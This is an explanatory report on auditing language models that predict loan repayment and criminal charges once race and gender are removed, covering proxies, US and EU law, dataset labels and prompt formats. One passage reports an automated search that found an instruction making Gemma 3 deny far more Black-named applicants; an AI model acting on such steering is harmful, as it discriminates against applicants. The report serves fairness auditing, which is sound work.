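# Removing race and gender from language models that predict criminal charges and creditworthiness: effects on fairness and how to audit them

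## What it means to hide race and gender from a language model

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This ability can be used to predict whether a borrower will repay from a description of the borrower, or to identify a likely charge from a police report. In both settings, race and gender are protected attributes, which means that the law or a policy forbids basing the decision on them. A common safeguard is to delete them from the text before giving it to the model.

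An invented loan application shows what the deletion does. In one version the file states both attributes:

> Applicant: Latoya Washington, 34, Black, female. Home: Detroit, Michigan. Education: Howard University. Job: dental hygienist. Income: $61,000 a year. Credit score: 668. Request: $12,000 over 48 months. Will the applicant repay? Answer Y or N.

In the other it states neither:

> Applicant: Latoya Washington, 34. Home: Detroit, Michigan. Education: Howard University. Job: dental hygienist. Income: $61,000 a year. Credit score: 668. Request: $12,000 over 48 months. Will the applicant repay? Answer Y or N.

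An auditor can run the same model on both versions of the file, one that states race and gender (the included run) and one that omits them (the excluded run). The versions differ by only two words, and most of the omitted information can still be inferred from the name, job, city and university in the shorter one. Latoya is a woman's name, and in the United States mostly a Black woman's. Most dental hygienists are women, and most residents of Detroit are Black. Howard is a historically Black university, and *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) puts the white share of its students at 1%.

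### The model as a classifier

At each step, a language model scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the text. Classification uses only a few of these scores. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested mortgage decisions by blocking every continuation except the letters A (approve) and B (deny). They counted a higher score for A as an approval and used the difference between the two scores as the model's confidence. The restriction also prevents refusals, so the auditor gets a decision on every case, including any the model would otherwise have declined to judge.

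A model forced to choose an answer may give one that has nothing to do with the borrower. Tripathy and Buckmann mostly used the version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that Google had tuned to follow instructions. The untuned version approved every application regardless of credit score, probably, they think, because A, the letter for approval, is more common than B in ordinary text. Such a model would show no racial gap. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) gave a German credit dataset to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, which similarly rated almost everyone a good risk. The gap between men and women was close to zero, but the predictions were nearly worthless, with accuracy near 50%.

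The model can make these predictions with no training on the task, which researchers call zero-shot. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) told each model that it was an expert in financial analysis, gave it the applicant's profile and asked for a Y or an N. The alternative, called few-shot, is to include a few solved cases before the new one. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), an early test of re-offence prediction, showed the model 50 past defendants with their outcomes before each new one, then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. It tested prompts with and without race and found no clear trend with model size in either case.

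Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on more text or on labelled cases, but it does not guarantee good predictions. Azime and colleagues tested ten open models from 2023 and 2024, including two fine-tuned for finance. With the data in its default format (changing the format changes the results), none of the ten beat a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that the team had trained on the same kind of loans. Language models have been attractive here because nobody needs to build or train anything.

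### Charges and loans

In a criminal case, a prosecutor reads the police report and decides whether to file charges and which ones. A California law passed in 2022 requires prosecutors to make their initial decision from a narrative with race, names and skin colour removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, built software that uses a language model to black out these details, and prosecutors relied on it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. A person still decides those cases. A model that predicted the charge, or the risk of a new offence, would be part of the decision itself, and the harmful error would be a false positive. Someone wrongly charged has to find a defence, may wait for trial in jail and may carry the record of the case for years. Someone the model wrongly marks as likely to re-offend may lose bail or parole.

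In lending, the harm usually comes from rejecting an applicant who would have repaid. That person goes without the house or the degree, or borrows elsewhere on worse terms. Azime and colleagues add that the harm can last, because a bank's past decisions affect how creditworthy the person looks later. Wrongly approving a loan also does harm, since it leaves someone with a debt they cannot pay. A lender can also approve everybody and still treat them differently through the interest rate. Cook and Kazinnik cite research on American mortgages in which minority borrowers paid interest rates about 0.07 to 0.08 percentage points higher than comparable borrowers, or roughly $765 million a year in total. They also acknowledge that lenders do not normally let a language model make the decision directly, so their experiments, like most in this area, show what would happen if a lender did.

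### Fairness through unawareness

The idea behind the deletion has a name and a short formal definition. Varley and Belle (2019), in *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models*, write the predictor as a mapping

f: X → ŷ, with A ∉ X

where X is the set of details that the predictor receives, ŷ is its prediction and A is the protected attribute. Any mapping of this form satisfies fairness through unawareness. Nothing in the definition refers to how f behaves, so a lender can meet it by deleting a column.

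The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) restates the standard for language models in terms of behaviour, as M(X) = M(X without A). This means that the model M must give the same output whether or not the text mentions the group. An auditor can detect a failure by comparing the model's outputs with and without the mention. But a model that passes could still mark an applicant down for her race. If the name Latoya already conveys her race, the word "Black" adds little, and the model could give the same answer both times.

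Unawareness in this sense is deliberate. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from cases where nobody has the information because the law restricts its collection or people choose not to give it. In an audit, a lender that knows its applicants' race but withholds it from the model can still compare results by race, while a lender that never had the information must estimate it first.

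The standard is undermined by proxies, details that are not themselves protected attributes but partly reveal them. Varley and Belle give the example of a person's name, which reveals a good deal about ethnicity and sex. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, adds ZIP codes and occupations. Following earlier work, Sharma distinguishes a simple proxy, a single revealing detail, from a complex proxy, a set of details that together reveal the group. Browsing history, an example from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), is a complex proxy because a single visited page may reveal nothing about a person's gender while the whole list reveals it fairly well. Deleting proxies one at a time can therefore leave a complex one in place.

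### Associations from general text

Conventional models also have the proxy problem, but they acquire it differently. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank that trains a system on twenty years of its own loans, with no record of skin colour. The system learns to use postcode to predict default. If postcodes also correlate with skin colour, the model contains a proxy that nobody put there. The legal scholars Barocas and Selbst call this a redundant encoding, because the remaining data still encode the omitted attribute. But the system learned everything it knows about postcodes from the bank's loan data, so it would have no information about them if the bank had left out the postcode column.

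A language model can often infer race from a name without consulting a table. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave several models the names and counties of Florida voters and asked for their race, using a one-sentence prompt with no examples. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right for 83.8% of a sample drawn equally from four groups, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The usual statistical method, which combines census figures on surnames with figures on the local population, was right for 68.2%. Adding the county to the full name raised accuracy by only one percentage point in Florida. In a separate sample of local elected officials, adding the city raised the same model's accuracy from 81.4% to 90.4%.

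Researchers who compare language models with conventional table models have to plan for the language models' outside knowledge. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) tested a conventional table model and three open language models on the same loans. They first removed the address, partly to keep the language models from using outside knowledge about places. The address was also a problem for the table model, because nearly every entry was unique.

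The associations cover groups as well as places, and early evidence of this came from GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues asked it to predict income and reoffending without giving it any solved examples, and its predictions showed larger gaps between groups than those of conventional models trained on the same datasets. They attribute the bias to GPT-3.5's training text. That is plausible, but both datasets are public, so the training text may have included them.

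Dialect also carries racial associations, and deleting explicit mentions of race could backfire. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues found that models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text named their race, but negative judgments when only dialect implied it. If a given model follows this pattern, deleting the word "Black" from a witness statement in African American Vernacular English could make the model's judgments more negative, because the dialect remains. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models tested rated writing in this dialect as less professional in tone than writing in standard English.

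### Inferring, acting and unequal outcomes

When someone says that a model "still sees race" after race is deleted from the text, they may mean that the remaining text reveals a person's race, that the model's answer depends on race, or that results differ between racial groups. Any of these can be true while another is false.

Walia and colleagues tested whether police reports from across the United States reveal an arrestee's race. Using full reports, a predictor could rank a random non-White arrestee as more likely to be non-White than a random White arrestee from the same county 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the details that California's law requires removing, the figure was still 70%. The test measured how well race could be inferred from the reports and did not involve any charging decisions.

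A model can hold information about race or gender without using it in its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and one of White Americans. Gemma 3 approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. Only 22 pairs received different answers, with the White name approved in 12 and the Black name in 10. Yet the numbers that represented the two applications inside the model grew further apart as the computation proceeded, and the gap was much larger than for two names from the same group. When the researchers magnified this difference and added it back at the middle stages, nearly all of the 32 White-name approvals in a smaller sample became denials.

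The model internally distinguished Black names from White ones, but under an ordinary prompt this did not affect its decisions. An automated search for harmful instructions found one that did produce a disparity. It told the model to weigh the applicant's name and "regional markers", without mentioning race, and approvals fell to 10% for Black names, compared with about 38% for White names.

Cook and Kazinnik tested five language models from mid-2024 on 197 applicant profiles. They replaced race with a university, either Howard or Brigham Young, and kept the applicants' finances the same. All five models recommended a higher average interest rate for the Howard graduates, by 0.01 to 0.16 percentage points. Depending on the model, the two rates differed for between 7% and 51% of the profiles. Fewer than 1% of Brigham Young's students are Black, but it is also a Mormon university, so religion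 may explain some of the gap.

Outcomes can differ between groups even without such dependence. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of 660 or more, and 60 of 100 applicants from one group meet that cutoff, compared with 45 of 100 from another. The lender would treat Latoya Washington, who scores 668, the same as anyone else with her score, yet the groups' approval rates would differ by 15 percentage points. Sharma notes that real credit scores differ between demographic groups. Lenders and regulators have nonetheless come to accept them as inputs, though whether a lender must justify the resulting gap is a legal question.

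The reverse can also happen. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in the first group and 60 in the second deserve approval. The model approves all of them and no one else, except that it turns down ten of the 60 because of the group their names suggest. Both groups then have an approval rate of 50%.

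## Which rule the system is held to

The lender in the last example turned down ten applicants because of the group their names suggested, yet it approved both groups at the same rate. It would pass an audit that compared approval rates but fail one that swapped the names on otherwise identical files. Both results would be correct because the audits apply different rules, so someone has to decide which rule the system must meet before an auditor can say whether it passes.

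A fairness rule can restrict the inputs a system uses, how it treats two people who differ only in race or gender, or how its outcomes differ across groups. Fairness through unawareness restricts inputs. American discrimination law deals mainly with treatment and outcomes, although the lending regulation also restricts inputs.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected attribute or a stand-in for it. Examples include a lender that charges women more and one that never mentions race but rejects applicants from certain streets because Black people live there. American courts generally require proof of intent, but they can infer intent from circumstances, such as when the lender's stated reason turns out to be an excuse.

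A rule that is neutral on its face has a disparate impact when it produces unequal outcomes without sufficient justification, even if no one intended to discriminate. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a case proceeds. The plaintiff identifies a specific policy and shows that it produces a statistically significant gap between groups. The lender must then show that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose. The only purpose courts have accepted in lending is judging whether people will repay. They have rejected the argument that market conditions allowed a lender to charge some groups more. Courts have not yet applied these principles to pricing by algorithm, but Coots and colleagues expect them to.

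Even a policy with a good reason behind it could fail if the lender could meet the same need another way with a smaller gap between groups. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, kept this condition in its official commentary until *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the whole doctrine.

A lender can satisfy one rule and break the other. In a hypothetical example, a lender's model approves anyone who has a credit score of at least 660 and has lived at the same address for three years. The model never receives an applicant's race or name. Out of 100 white and 100 Black applicants, 60 in each group meet the score requirement. Of those, 6 white applicants and 24 Black applicants fail the address requirement, so the model approves 54 white applicants and 36 Black applicants.

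Latoya Washington scores 668 but moved last year, so the model turns her down, as it would a white applicant with the same file. If the lender adopted the address condition for ordinary business reasons, this is not disparate treatment. But suppose the lender's records show that people who moved recently repay just as reliably as people who did not. The model then fails the disparate impact rule, because the condition denies loans to 24 Black applicants without improving the lender's predictions, and dropping it would bring approvals to 60 in each group. A credit score cutoff that also produced a gap would be easier to defend, because scores help to predict repayment.

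### What American lenders may use and collect

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 at first banned credit discrimination based only on sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The law applies to every aspect of a credit transaction, including the interest rate as well as the approval. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, lets a lender consider any information it obtains, as long as the lender does not use it to discriminate on a forbidden ground.

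The official commentary also limits which protected attributes a statistical scoring system may use. It may use age as a variable if it does not count old age against an applicant, but it may not use any other protected attribute. To qualify as such a system, a model must meet statistical standards, and the lender must validate it on its own data. A language model that nobody has tested on the lender's loans would presumably count as a "judgmental system" instead, which may consider age only to assess a relevant element of creditworthiness. Deleting "Black" and "female" from Latoya Washington's file therefore leaves another problem, since the file also gives her age as 34.

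Regulation B generally prevents lenders from asking about race or sex. A lender may collect the information for a self-test of its own compliance, but the CFPB commentary forbids using it to judge creditworthiness. Mortgage lenders must ask for race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor home lending. The CFPB has set January 1, 2028 as the date by which lenders must comply with a separate requirement to collect data on small-business loans.

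For most personal loans, the lender has no record of race to use in an audit. Coots and colleagues had to use estimates of race based on surname and address, and of gender based on first name.

### The federal withdrawal from disparate impact

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact cases. The CFPB proposed removing the test that November. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

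Regulation B now states that ECOA contains no effects test. A neutral criterion violates ECOA only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on protected grounds. The CFPB bases this on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which covers conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other protected grounds, and the CFPB reads that phrase as referring only to the reasons for an action.

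Opponents replied that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed looking at effects, and that a federal appeals court had accepted claims based on effects under ECOA. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows such claims. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency with authority over some lenders, especially in car finance, followed on August 7, 2026. In the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, it announced it would bring no more disparate impact cases but would still pursue disparate treatment under ECOA. The FTC also changed compliance obligations from three earlier settlements involving car dealers.

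The Justice Department, the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had already abandoned the doctrine, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The article describes an earlier case against Luther Burbank Savings, a California bank that had set a $400,000 minimum for its large mortgages. The Justice Department alleged that this neutral rule shut out Black and Hispanic borrowers, and the case ended in a 2012 consent order.

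None of this repeals a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims against mortgage lenders under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015. California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have written disparate impact into state law, and the FTC accepts that its statement does not override such laws. California's legislators have also passed a bill to let the state increase enforcement, as Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*.

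A court may restore the old federal rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB over its changes on October 29, 2026. The federal government may also challenge the states. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes a statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, which the FTC proposed in July in response to an executive order about state laws that require changes to what AI systems produce.

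The same CFPB rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special purpose credit programs, which extend credit to a group that would otherwise go without. These lenders could previously define the group by race or sex lawfully. In August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged these programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

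Two legal questions remain unclear for anyone auditing a language model. The first is whether it is disparate treatment if the model marks Latoya Washington down because of associations with her name that it picked up from general text. The lender did not design the model to do this and may not know that it does, and the new wording on intentional proxies does not settle the question. A lender that learned of the pattern from an audit and kept using the model would have a harder time denying intent. The second is whether lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may, but it declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, and neither endorsed nor forbade the practice.

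### Charging decisions in California

California's race-blind charging law, AB 2778, passed unanimously and has applied to prosecutors since 2025. Under the state justice department's 2024 guidelines, offices must hide three kinds of information from the prosecutor who makes the initial decision: explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, people's names, and physical descriptions, especially skin colour or complexion.

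The statute limits this first reading to the question of whether to charge at all. A second review, with the complete file, decides which charges to bring, so race is hidden for only part of the process. The office must document its reasons if the second review reverses the first result. Gender is not on the list, so "he" and "she" can stay in the report. Addresses are not on the list either, and Walia and colleagues identify this as an important gap in the mandate.

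The state encouraged offices to automate redaction with AI, and told them to confirm its accuracy on a representative set of documents and keep monitoring it. An office can meet all these requirements and still charge one group far more often than another, because the law regulates only what the prosecutor reads. When Walia and colleagues asked California's 58 counties about compliance in early 2025, 29 reported using the team's redaction software, 17 reported using something else, five acknowledged they were not complying, and seven did not answer.

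AB 2778 was written with human readers in mind. If a language model predicted a charge from the unredacted report and the prosecutor saw the prediction before making the first decision, the redacted information could still influence that decision through the prediction. An auditor would have to check the text given to the model as well as the text given to the prosecutor.

California also has a rule based on outcomes. Its Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use statistics to show that prosecutors more often sought serious charges against people of their race than against others in a similar position. Defendants do not have to prove intent, so even perfect redaction of race would not defeat such a claim.

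### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. Its high-risk class includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. It also includes tools that police or prosecutors use to assess the risk that someone will offend or re-offend, and tools that help judicial authorities interpret facts and apply the law. The Act forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime.

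The AI Act allows high-risk systems, but their providers must, among other duties, examine training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups. The EU's older Racial Equality Directive, from 2000, comes closer to an outcome rule. It prohibits neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. This is called indirect discrimination and closely resembles disparate impact.

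The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and criminal justice, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The ban on crime prediction from profiling alone has applied since February 2025.

European auditors also face missing data, because data protection law gives special protection to data on racial or ethnic origin. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Gender data does not have this special protection, so ordinary data protection rules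 apply to it. The European Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus would have extended the permission to companies that only use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk class, so an auditor should consult the amended text.

### Whether decisions should be blind

The argument for blindness is that a loan applicant is entitled to a decision based on her own record, and that a lender who changes the decision because of race wrongs someone, however good its motives. The FTC argues that disparate impact law pushes lenders to make such changes. Almost any policy affects some groups more than others, so in the FTC's view the only reliable protection against a lawsuit is to adjust decisions until the groups have equal outcomes. The legal scholar Gail Heriot, whom the FTC quotes, promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had mattered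 in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and by 2020 she had not had to pay.

On this view, a gap proves little, because groups can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the lender. The size of the gap may also be uncertain, because enforcers rely on estimates of race where records are missing, and the FTC criticises these estimates for high error rates among minorities. The CFPB adds that fear of liability may discourage lenders from using AI models that could extend credit to more people.

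The opposing argument is that blindness can leave an unjustified disadvantage in place. The 24 Black applicants in the invented example lost their loans because of a condition that did not benefit the lender, and a ban on intentional discrimination would not help them. Opponents of the CFPB's rule argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. They also denied that disparate impact law requires quotas. A lender may keep a gap that creditworthiness explains, and it can usually approve one more good borrower without rejecting another.

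A blind model can also misestimate some groups' risk. Coots and colleagues examined about 80,000 personal loans from an online lending platform whose conventional model used neither race nor gender. If the platform had priced risk accurately, loans to each group should have been about equally profitable. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the team trained a blind model on the same information. The team's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers.

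Women were therefore paying too much for their level of risk, while Black borrowers were getting comparatively good terms. Leaving race and gender out of a model does not always hurt the group one would expect. Coots and colleagues could correct the errors by giving the model race and gender, but they conclude that a lender who did so would violate fair lending law.

Much of the disagreement depends on how well the creditworthiness defence works. If courts reliably accept it, a lender with a sound model doesn't need to balance its decisions by race. The FTC maintains that business defences often provide little protection in practice. But opponents of the CFPB rule noted that its proposal gave no examples of lenders balancing by race, which is a serious weakness in an argument that lenders are driven to do so.

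Deleting the race label may not make a language model's decision blind to race, so even someone who thinks race should play no part in a loan decision has reason to test whether a name or dialect changes the answer. The test can use invented applicants, so nobody has to estimate anyone's race and the FTC's objection to doubtful statistics does not apply. That objection is harder to avoid in an audit of real applicants' outcomes when the lender has no record of race.

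| Rule | What the auditor must establish | Test |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2778 | The first reader sees no race or ethnicity, names or skin colour | Search redacted reports for anything missed |
| Regulation B on scoring variables | No protected attribute except age enters the score | Inspect every input |
| Disparate treatment | The decision does not depend on a protected attribute or a stand-in for it | Run paired tests, then examine why the lender chose each criterion |
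| Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination in the EU | Any gap has a sufficient justification | Compare outcomes by group, then test whether each criterion is needed and whether an alternative would narrow the gap |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The provider has looked for bias in its data and acted on it | Review the data and the provider's records |

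## Preparing the cases, the outcome labels and the prompts

To compare outcomes by group, an auditor needs real cases, each with a description of the person, the person's race or gender, and a label, which is the recorded outcome treated as the right answer. Public datasets rarely have all three in good condition. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fair machine learning from 2014 to mid-2021. The most popular datasets were a census file on incomes, the COMPAS records (81 uses) and the German credit data (35 uses), in that order. Fabris and colleagues doubt that any of the three suits general-purpose fairness testing.

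### The records and their gaps

COMPAS is a commercial score that rates how likely a defendant is to re-offend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and searched the county's records for later arrests by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% had errors. The search could easily miss arrests outside the county. The sheriff's office entered each defendant's race, which may not match how defendants describe themselves.

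The COMPAS file that most researchers use covers 7,214 people over two years, and it contains a processing error. ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of follow-up, but kept them if they already had a new arrest. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the file therefore includes 998 re-arrested people who should have been dropped. Without them, the two-year re-arrest rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rate hardly changes, because it depends only on people with no new arrest. But an auditor who gives the model solved examples from the file, or tells it the file's re-arrest rate, would overstate how common re-arrest is.

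The German credit data describe 1,000 applicants, with 20 details each and a label of good or bad risk. They are old enough to give amounts in Deutsche Mark, and they do not record race. One column combines sex with marital status, but Fabris and colleagues point to a 2019 re-examination which showed that nobody can reliably recover sex from it. Researchers have continued to report gender gaps based on this column, including the near-zero gap that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-3.5.

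For American mortgages, the main public source is the data that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). It includes race, ethnicity, sex, income, loan amount, location and the lender's decision. The public version has no credit scores, so applicants who look alike in the data may have had very different scores, and a racial gap in lenders' decisions could reflect discrimination or differences in creditworthiness. The data also doesn't record whether the borrower repaid.

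Police reports are the natural input for predicting a charge, but they name victims and witnesses, so an auditor will usually need an agreement with a prosecutor's office to get them. They also give only the officer's account. Booking records are easier to analyse, but they suit a different prediction task. *Interpreting Criminal Charge Prediction and Its Algorithmic Bias* (Khan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 17,335 people in Newark, New Jersey, to predict whether someone would face another charge in the next two years, whereas a prosecutor reading a police report has to decide what to do about one incident.

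### What the labels measure

A charge records a prosecutor's decision to accuse someone formally, which may be wrong or biased, and does not establish guilt. Khan and colleagues concluded that their model, which was not a language model, relied on criminal history and hardly at all on race. They did not study bias in past charging decisions. If Newark's prosecutors had charged one group more readily, that group would have longer criminal histories, and a model could reproduce the bias from the histories alone.

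An invented example shows how such a bias can escape an audit. Police arrest 100 Black and 100 white people for the same offence, and the evidence justifies charging 40 in each group. Prosecutors charge those 80 people, but they also charge 15 of the other 60 Black arrestees and 3 of the other 60 white arrestees. The model reproduces the charging record perfectly, and the auditor has only that record to check it against.

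| | Black arrestees | White arrestees |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence justifies a charge | 40 | 40 |
| Prosecutors charged | 55 | 43 |
| Model predicts a charge | 55 | 43 |
| Model's errors, judged by the charging record | 0 | 0 |
| Model's errors, judged by the evidence | 15 | 3 |

The model predicts a charge for 25% of the Black arrestees who should have gone free and 5% of the white ones, but any measure of its errors against the record would show no bias. A better model would predict charges for only the 40 people in each group with enough evidence against them. An auditor using the record would find a racial gap in that model's errors, because it would seem to miss 15 of the 55 charges against Black arrestees (27%) and 3 of the 43 against white arrestees (7%).

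The auditor can still see the difference in predicted charges, 55 against 43, because counting predictions requires no label. But the auditor can't determine from the counts whether the evidence explains the difference. One remedy is to have experienced lawyers read a sample of redacted reports and judge the evidence themselves. Dismissals and acquittals are also useful, although they too are officials' decisions.

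Re-arrest is an equally poor stand-in for re-offending. Someone who commits a crime and is never caught counts as a success, while an innocent person who is arrested counts as a re-offender. Residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood will have more past arrests and more later ones, so a model that predicts from past arrests will look accurate there. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues consider datasets like COMPAS a poor fit for comparing fairness methods, partly because of measurement biases like this one. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) uses the COMPAS records but presents the results only as a technical comparison with earlier work, because the data contain no reliable ground truth.

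With loans, most of the labels may be missing, because only people who receive a loan can repay it. *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020) covers 247,443 loan requests, of which 20,668, about 8%, received funding. The funded borrowers were safer than average, with overdue debts averaging about $1,100, compared with $3,455 across all requests. Nobody knows how many of the other 92% would have repaid. If lenders had turned away reliable applicants from one group, those applicants would be missing from the repayment data an auditor would use to look for the problem.

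A dataset can use approval as its label instead. This label covers every applicant, but it treats the lender's past decisions as the correct answers, as in the charging example.

### Turning a record into text

Most of these datasets are tables, and a language model reads text. Converting a row of a table into text is called serialization. Part of Latoya Washington's file could become a list of fields:

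> {age: 34, income: 61000, credit_score: 668, loan_months: 48}

It could also become a sentence:

> A 34-year-old who earns $61,000 a year and has a credit score of 668 is applying for a 48-month loan.

The model may respond differently to the same information in a different format. A template written in natural sentences can also put gender back into a file after the auditor has deleted it, because English prose about a person often needs "he" or "she".

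Some researchers leave a dataset's codes in the prompt. *FFT* (2023) gave the model a criminal record as values labelled x1 to x7, with a key explaining that x1 was age and x7 was demographic identity. *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (Feng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used both table-like and descriptive prompts, because some of its financial datasets had dozens of columns or symbols with no stated meaning. If a model cannot identify what a column means, it cannot apply its general knowledge, useful or prejudiced, to that column, so results from coded records may not apply to readable ones.

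### Format and gender gaps in *Accept or Deny?*

The fullest test of serialization in lending is *Accept or Deny?*, which Azime and colleagues released in August 2025. They report using 614 cases from Ghana, 1,000 from Germany (the German credit data) and 1,451 from the United States. The Ghanaian and American figures are probably swapped, because the American fields the study describes match a public loan file that OpenML's *Loan-Predication* (2022) lists with 614 rows.

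The ten models were eight versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, plus the two finance models, both called FinMA. Azime and colleagues held back 20% of each dataset for testing and trained their logistic regression on the rest. They gave the language models the cases in seven formats, including field lists, web-page code and full sentences, and averaged the results over three wordings of the question. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses.

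With no solved examples and the default JSON format (the field list in the first version of Latoya's file), most models did no better than a rule that approved everyone or rejected everyone. On the Ghanaian data, an instruction-tuned Gemma model did best when each field became a short phrase such as "age is 32", and a large Llama model did best with full sentences. On the German data, the finance models did best with bulleted lists or a short sentence for each field. A few of these combinations modestly beat the logistic regression, which no model did with JSON. But no format was best for every model and dataset, and more natural text did not reliably improve accuracy. The wording of the question also affected the results, most of all on the German data.

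The gender results below are for JSON prompts without solved examples. Each figure is the equal opportunity gap, which is the percentage-point difference between men and women in how often applicants with a favourable label received a favourable prediction. In the study, a positive figure means women did worse.

| | Germany | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 38 | −3 | 35 |
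| Logistic regression | −8 | 5 | −1 |
| FinMA-7B-full | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | −2 | 2 | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test sets seem too small for the 16-point and 17-point gaps to be good evidence of bias. Azime and colleagues single out these gaps as signs of bias and warn that models fine-tuned on financial data may amplify past discrimination. But random guessing, shown in the first row of the table, cannot favour men, and it produced gaps more than twice as large. *Societal biases reinforcement through machine learning* (2020) describes what appears to be the same American file and counts 113 women among 597 applicants. A 20% test set would contain about 23 women, perhaps 15 of them with a favourable label, so the predictions for two or three people could produce a 17-point gap. The zeros in the bottom row may only mean that the model gave everyone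 the same answer.

The two formats closest to ordinary prose tended to raise F1 scores but also to widen the disparities. On the American data, instruction tuning made Gemma fairer in some formats and more biased in others.

Azime and colleagues then added two, four, six or eight solved cases to the prompt, with equal numbers of men and women. F1 scores rose by between 4.9% and 59.6% compared with prompts without examples. Most of the gain came from the first two examples, and gains were largest on the American data. Balancing the examples by gender did not ensure balanced results. With eight examples, the equal opportunity gap exceeded 10 points in some formats on the Ghanaian data, and fairness generally declined on the American data.

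The labels are also a problem, because all the prompts asked whether the applicant was likely to repay, but the Ghanaian label records whether the bank granted the loan. The source cited for that data, *Gender discrimination in commercial banks' credit markets in ghana* (Sackey and Amponsah, 2018), used banks' application records to study credit rationing and discrimination against women. The American label seems to be a lending decision too, as *Societal biases reinforcement through machine learning* reports that 31% of the applications were refused. If a bank had wrongly refused a woman a loan, a model that correctly predicted she would repay would have been marked wrong.

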